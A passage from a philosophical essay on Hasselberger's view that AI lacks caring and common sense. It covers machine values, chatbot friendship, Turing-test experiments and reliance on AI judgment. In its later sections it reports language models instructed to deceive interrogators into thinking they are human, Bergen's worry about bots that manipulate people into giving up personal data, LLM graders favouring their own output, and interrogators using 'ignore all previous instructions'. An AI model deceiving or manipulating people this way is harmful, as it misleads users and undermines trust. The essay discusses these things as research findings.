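His main opponents on that claim are functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of. On this view, someone understands "betrayal" if they apply the word correctly, draw the right conclusions from it and ask good questions about doubtful cases. People judge each other's understanding this way all the time. A teacher marking an essay on *Othello* doesn't ask whether the student has ever had her heart broken. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, Sloman argues that suitably programmed computers can understand the symbols they manipulate. He thinks the dispute over whether they "really" understand is a matter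 of definition, though an ethical question remains.

Iago is a good test of how much someone must care to understand love. He understands Othello's love and Desdemona's generosity better than anyone else in the play, and uses that understanding to destroy them both. He wishes neither of them well, so one can grasp what love is without caring about the people who feel it. Hasselberger could reply that Iago cares a great deal about his own injured pride, and that this is how he knows where to hurt Othello. That reply is plausible, but it would mean that understanding love requires only caring about something, no matter what.

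Jacob Browning, a philosopher who has worked in New York University's computer science department, takes a different approach and answers a different Haugeland paper, "Representational Genera", which argued that machines lack the worldly experience needed to describe a picture or to imagine a scene from a description. In *Making Common Sense*, an article for the magazine Noema, Browning replies with two OpenAI systems that were then new, CLIP, which matches descriptions to images, and DALL-E, which makes images from descriptions. To draw a "football player evading a defender", DALL-E has to give the players clothes, a field, and either a soccer ball at their feet or an American football in their hands, but not both, none of which is specified in the request. Browning concludes that machine understanding isn't all-or-nothing and that general intelligence is only "a bundle of skills".

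This is a good answer about pictures, but it doesn't address giving a damn. It does suggest a middle position, in which a model might have most of the skills that make up an understanding of betrayal, such as recognising it, explaining it and predicting its effect on a friendship, and lack only what the betrayed friend knows from having lived through it. Browning himself doesn't treat the matter as closed. He co-edited a book of essays on Haugeland called *Giving a Damn* and later published a paper arguing that large language models don't understand us.

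Lemelin rejects the middle position. He calls a theory additive if it treats human understanding as the skills a machine could have plus an extra ingredient, such as a sense of self. He reads Haugeland as holding that caring changes all the other skills as well. Functionalists say that a plane really does fly, although it doesn't flap its wings, but Lemelin denies that a model and a person both read in the way that a plane and a bird both fly. In his account of giving a damn, a biologist who cares about her work checks results that don't fit, and in the extreme case she is prepared to give up the whole framework of her field, and with it her idea of who she is.

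That is a much clearer account of caring than Hasselberger's. But if reading without caring isn't reading at all, however good the interpretation, then no essay a model writes about *Othello* could count for or against the view. The disagreement with functionalists is then about how to use the word "understand", much as Sloman expected, though whether machines care about anything remains a real question.

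### Having a value

Two years after the essay, Hasselberger and Lott made the question about caring more practical by asking what it would take for a machine to have values. A car that beeps until everyone buckles up operates in line with the value of human safety, because its designers built that concern into it. But it doesn't value safety the way a parent values the safety of the children in the back seat. Hasselberger and Lott deny that special-purpose AI systems have any values in this second sense, right or wrong, so they find it misleading to describe AI alignment as the problem of giving machines the right ones.

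Their main reason is that people value things in relation to one another, as parts of a whole life, not that machines feel nothing. This is why the cook in the burning house doesn't really value omelets, however many he makes. They leave open whether common sense also requires felt emotion. The 2021 essay seems to assume it does, since Hasselberger writes there that people know love and guilt "from the 'inside'". The later position is easier to defend, because an observer can see whether someone weighs one good sensibly against another, but not what she feels.

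They also reject the idea that engineers could first build a human-level intelligence and then add values to it. They argue that acting intelligently at all requires treating some things as good and others as harmful. Many AI safety researchers follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in thinking that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they define intelligence differently. Bostrom means skill in finding means to an end, which someone with foolish ends can still have, while Hasselberger and Lott include the choice of sensible ends.

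Someone who has a value should act on it in situations that nobody prepared her for. Developers can check for this in a model by training it in one kind of situation and testing it in another. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) did this with older Claude models in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It also helped to train on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

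That pattern fits Hasselberger and Lott's account fairly well, since the model trained only on matching cases resembles the car that beeps. It doesn't show that the other models had values of their own, because a habit can spread widely without anyone caring about it. The training also doesn't always spread. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Few people would say that someone who was honest only at work valued honesty.

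### Tools and friends

If a machine did have values and a life in which they fitted together, it would be odd to keep treating it as equipment. Hasselberger and Lott argue in *Why AGI could not be (just) a tool* (2024) that anything with truly general, human-level intelligence could lead its own life, with its own purposes and an integrated hierarchy of goals. It might be extremely helpful, but it would not be merely a tool. They conclude that any machine that was merely a tool would lack capacities essential to human intelligence, and so would not be genuine AGI.

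The dilemma depends on what one means by AGI. A company that uses the term for a machine able to do almost any paid work could accept the whole argument and carry on, because it never wanted a machine with a life of its own. The argument would be a problem for that company only if broad competence brought independent purposes with it. No definition can settle whether it does, so engineers would have to find out by building such machines. That is a good reason to think about the possibility beforehand.

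Many people who use chatbots such as Replika describe them as friends, and the usual objection is that a chatbot doesn't care about its user. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, accept this but argue that the user can't be a friend to the chatbot either. Friends, they argue, care about each other's good for its own sake, which makes sense only if the other has a good of its own. They regard present systems as tools, without a good of their own.

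Lott and Hasselberger explain this by comparing a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But what counts as good condition in a car depends on what people want cars for, while a camel's heart and lungs serve the camel's own life, whether or not anyone rides it. A chatbot, they argue, is like the car. When Replika's maker switched off erotic roleplay in 2023, some users were distraught, and one compared it to losing a best friend. Lott and Hasselberger think this distress makes perfect sense as a response to losing something comforting, but that it would be confused to worry that the change had hurt the chatbot.

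Lott and Hasselberger argue that neither a chatbot's software nor the character it plays has a good of its own, because the company designs both to serve people's needs. This is their reply to the objection that users love the character, not the software. To distinguish the two, they imagine Lamentbot, a program that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding. A virus that made the character cheerful would be good for the character but would break the program.

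But something can serve people's needs and still have a good of its own. Lott and Hasselberger themselves point out that people breed gentle dogs for company, and that these dogs still have a good of their own because they are living beings. The argument therefore depends on the difference between living things and artifacts. Lott and Hasselberger admit they have no full account of what it is to have a good of one's own, and they leave open whether a society has one.

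The camel example also helps explain Haugeland's claim that computers don't give a damn. Something with no good of its own has nothing to lose, which would explain why nothing matters to it. But having a good of its own isn't enough to make something care, since a tree has one and presumably doesn't care about anything. The argument covers only current AI systems. A machine that led its own life, like the genuine AGI of the 2024 paper, would presumably have a good of its own, so a person could be a friend to it, and selling subscriptions to it would be much harder to justify.

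## Conversation, the Turing test and trust in machines

The Turing test uses conversation to judge machines. In The New Atlantis, Hasselberger lists many reasons people converse, including to share a laugh, make someone feel welcome, put others in their place, gossip, bribe, seduce, or sell a refrigerator. Some aims appear only after the conversation has started. For example, two people in an elevator might chat to pass the time, discover a shared interest, and keep discussing it as they walk down the hall.

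Conversation can also change the people who take part in it. Socrates talks his companions into positions they used to oppose, although Hasselberger admits that these conversations are scripted. A stranger's careless word can make someone worry that she is unlikeable and start to hear her friends' remarks with suspicion. Someone else may come to see an enemy as a possible friend and hear care in what used to sound like disdain. The words may be the same as before, but they mean something new to the listener because of what now matters to her. Hasselberger thinks this happens all the time, which is why he considers conversation very hard for computer science to imitate.

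### Eugene Goostman

At a Royal Society event in 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges that it was human, and the BBC called the event historic. Each judge had only five minutes. The chatbot's persona was an unruly Ukrainian teenager writing in a second language, so the judges forgave bad grammar, gaps in knowledge and abrupt changes of subject. Larson calls the program a fraud, and Hasselberger points out that it did not convince the other two-thirds.

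Fooling a third of the interrogators counted as success because of a prediction Turing made in 1950. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this prediction was separate from the test itself, in which Turing asked whether a machine could fool the interrogator as often as a man pretending to be a woman could.

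Larson explains Goostman's evasions by saying that machines can't guess what a remark means in its context. Hasselberger adds that they can't because following a conversation, like following *Othello*, requires thick concepts, which matter to people because people are living beings. A simpler explanation is that Goostman's programmers had written rules for responding to particular words and phrases, so it had little to say once a judge left the topics they had prepared. It was a late product of classical AI, so readers in 2021 could learn very little about deep learning from its failings.

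### Alan Jacobs on charity and prayer

The essay drew little published discussion. Most notices were excerpts or brief recommendations, such as a paragraph by Aging with Dignity, an American non-profit, calling it a "fascinating exploration". Larson seems not to have replied in print. The one substantial response was *Where Turing Tests Go Wrong*, an article in The Hedgehog Review by the literary scholar Alan Jacobs (2021). Jacobs fully endorses Hasselberger's account of conversation and asks why tricks like Goostman's work on people.

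He offers two compatible explanations. One comes from the technology critic Jaron Lanier, who argues that a Turing test also tests the human judge. If a machine seems intelligent, it may have improved, or the judge may have lowered her standards. Jacobs suspects that many people have lowered theirs after dealing with automated telephone lines and with human agents who read from a script and sound much like the machine.

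The other explanation is what the philosopher Donald Davidson called the *principle of charity*. People enter a conversation assuming that the other person makes sense, and they are very reluctant to give up that assumption. When Goostman changed the subject for no reason, a charitable judge could take the chatbot for a bored teenager. Jacobs thinks Turing tests at their worst exploit this habit, which people need in order to talk to each other.

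Jacobs then makes a more radical argument, using an essay by C. S. Lewis about experiments on prayer. Volunteers in these experiments pray for the patients in one hospital but not for those in another, and researchers compare the recoveries. Lewis objected that the volunteers would only be saying prayers, which trained parrots could do just as well. Praying for the sick requires wanting them to recover, and the volunteers would have no reason to want this for only one hospital. Their real aim would be to find out what happens. Jacobs suspects that conversation differs from a plausible imitation of it in the same way. If people can't truly converse under experimental conditions, a useful Turing test is impossible.

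### Models that pass

Hasselberger wrote in 2021 that the Turing test "remains so challenging" for AI when "properly done". He was right at the time, and interrogators in some later experiments still correctly identified language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) got a very different result with newer models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

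In their experiments, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, and then said which was the person. Both tried to seem human. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. They told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background on the game. In some games they also gave it the *persona* of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Later they ran fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants. They included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were attentive.

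The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Pure guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine | Persona | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed for human far more often than the humans it competed against. Goostman made headlines in 2014 for fooling a third of judges, but that result looks less impressive beside ELIZA's, which won 27% of its games among the Prolific participants.

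Some of Goostman's methods did help the newer models. Like the Ukrainian teenager, the persona gives a machine an excuse for short answers and for not knowing things. Interrogators were most often right when they judged a witness by how directly it handled questions. One noticed that a witness kept answering questions with questions, one of the evasions Hasselberger describes. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the machine has to beat a real person in every game. That answers the charge that the interrogators would have believed anything, but the human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people told to play an introverted 19-year-old might have done as well as the model.

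In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 has since worked this out rather well. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned Finnish-language Turing test to the model and asked it to write the imitator's instructions. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who uses everyday expressions, hesitates, forgets details and sometimes answers evasively. Goostman used some of the same tricks, and no one had suggested them to the model.

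Segersven and Henttonen expected Finnish judges to spot the model, since there is less Finnish than English to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human at the end, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. There were too few games to rule out that such judges can spot the machine about two times in three. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but a typical judge asked only five questions and was answering someone else's at the same time, so the test may not have been much tougher than Goostman's.

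The judges did worst when they relied on language. In 23 exchanges they took slang or spoken Finnish as a sign of a human, and were right in only two and wrong in 15. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One respondent said not to worry so much about other people's opinions, while the other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked the first as human, citing a missing comma and a slangy verb but nothing about the advice.

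Questions about memories, feelings and tastes helped the Finnish judges a little. In an earlier test among rock climbers, Segersven and a colleague found that a model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Hasselberger would expect this, since he thinks human concepts grow out of bodily life. But in Jones and Bergen's games, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. They suggest that models can imitate answers about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because people have written so much about these things. People have written far less about fear on a rock face, so the climbing result may be due more to a shortage of text than to the model's lack of a body.

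Machines did worse in a spoken Turing test, *Human or Machine?* (2026). Judges took the best-scoring system in English for human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for human speakers. The systems included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so newer ones may sound more convincing.

Friends are also harder to fool than strangers. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models imitated a particular person's messages fairly well when strangers judged them, but failed when the judges knew the person. They built their own imitator from ten years of one team member's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with both the person and the machine, and 13 correctly told them apart, which could easily be luck. The researchers gave them a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and barred questions about their shared past. Without that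 ban, the first question might have revealed the machine, but the ban also removed much of what friends talk about.

### Can a test be a conversation?

In all the live games, the interrogator set out to find the human, and each witness set out to be chosen. Hasselberger uses conversation as an example of an activity whose aims nobody can fix in advance, but a Turing test does fix them. By his own argument against Larson, developers could therefore train an algorithm for the test. The models' success does not refute his account of conversation, but it shows that he was wrong to treat the Turing test as a good measure of conversation.

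Longer games might come closer to what he describes, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying games of an hour or more. But length alone may not expose the machine. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real online group discussions from ones that language models had written. They succeeded 61% of the time, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference. However, they only read the discussions, so they could not steer them in a new direction.

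Their results also bear on Jacobs's two explanations. In a three-party game, charity helps the human witness as much as the machine, so it can't explain why interrogators preferred GPT-4.5 to a person. Interrogators did best when they dropped charity and typed nonsense, said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though Jones and Bergen caution that the people who tried this may simply have been better interrogators. Lanier's point holds up better, although "lower standards" isn't quite the right description. Some interrogators had a mistaken idea of how machines behave, and chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Interrogators also mostly ignored intelligence, testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games.

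The comparison with prayer is weaker. People often converse with a further purpose, as in a job interview or on a first date, and Hasselberger's own list includes spying and selling. An interrogator who wants to identify the human can still become interested in what a witness says about music. Researchers can also study conversations without a guessing game. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. They changed their minds through conversation, as Socrates' companions did, without having to mistake the machine for a human.

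Jacobs could accept all this and still deny that the machine was conversing. Lewis's parrots say the right words, but they aren't praying, because they don't want anyone to recover. If machines fail to converse for a similar reason, no transcript or experiment can prove Jacobs wrong. *One to Zero*, a later New Atlantis review of David Bentley Hart's book *All Things Are Full of Gods*, takes a similar position. It grants that machines now seem to pass the Turing test, but presents Hart's argument that the words mean nothing to them.

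Anyone who says that a good performance is no evidence of understanding can't use a bad performance as evidence that understanding is missing. Larson and Hasselberger both used Goostman's bad performance that way.

### Handing over judgment

Hasselberger is less worried about science, which is Larson's main concern, than about the rest of life. He sees courts, hospitals, retirement homes, intelligence agencies and toymakers adopting AI systems that lack common sense, because people believe these systems are more accurate, consistent, efficient and fair than human beings. He warns of *dehumanisation*, meaning that people lose agency, knowledge and control when machines act in their place. He wants people to challenge biased algorithms, to value the understanding that literature can give, and to decide which areas of life to keep under their own control.

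The Turing test results are another reason to be careful. GPT-4.5 won twice as many games with the persona as without it, although the persona added nothing to its knowledge of medicine or law. So a machine's sounding human is no reason to trust its advice. People may also trust a machine without knowing it is one. Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models, and Bergen worries about bots that persuade people to reveal their social security numbers or vote for a particular party.

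Hasselberger had made a moral case against relying on algorithms in "Ethics beyond Computation", published in *Persons Without Qualities* (2019), a special issue of Social Research on algorithms and AI. He criticises "morality algorithms", such as a rule for whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid a crash. Drawing on Aristotle, he argues that much of what goes into a moral decision can't be quantified, including the context and the proper standard for judging it. He also argues that following a formula differs from acting on an understanding of what is good or justified. For example, a judge who passes whatever sentence a program recommends may pass a fair one, but if the defendant asks why he deserves it, she has no reason of her own to give him.

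The first argument is weaker now that people can describe a situation to a language model in ordinary prose, without first reducing it to a set of scores. The argument about the judge doesn't depend on what the machine can do, because even with excellent advice she couldn't explain a sentence she didn't understand.

But ignoring a machine's advice can do harm too, and in medicine the harm may be serious. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The 21 physicians it was compared with got about 20% right, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Doctors normally have that help, and with it the physicians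 would probably have done better.

Even so, the gap was wide enough that Hasselberger's phrase "supposedly superior" looks too dismissive of machine diagnosis. The system had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, so it must have had some ability to tell what was relevant. But these were simulated cases with a known diagnosis. A real patient may also have to decide whether another six months of life is worth a harsh treatment, and a diagnostic score doesn't measure how well a machine could help with that decision.

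Machines may also do worse on more open-ended work, such as writing a research report, where nobody knows beforehand what the key findings will be. A model might get every detail right and still miss those findings, which would be close to what Hasselberger means by failing to see what matters. People cannot safely leave the checking to the model either. Language models that grade written work can favour their own output, so it would be unwise to let one judge whether its own report is better than a colleague's.

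Another paper in the 2019 issue of Social Research argues that people who submit to machine judgment lose the skills they need when something unexpected happens. There is some evidence of this in medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they had it. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. If the AI was the cause, hospitals could have doctors do some procedures without it, as pilots practise flying by hand. The doctors would probably miss a few growths, but they would still be able to notice when the software is wrong.
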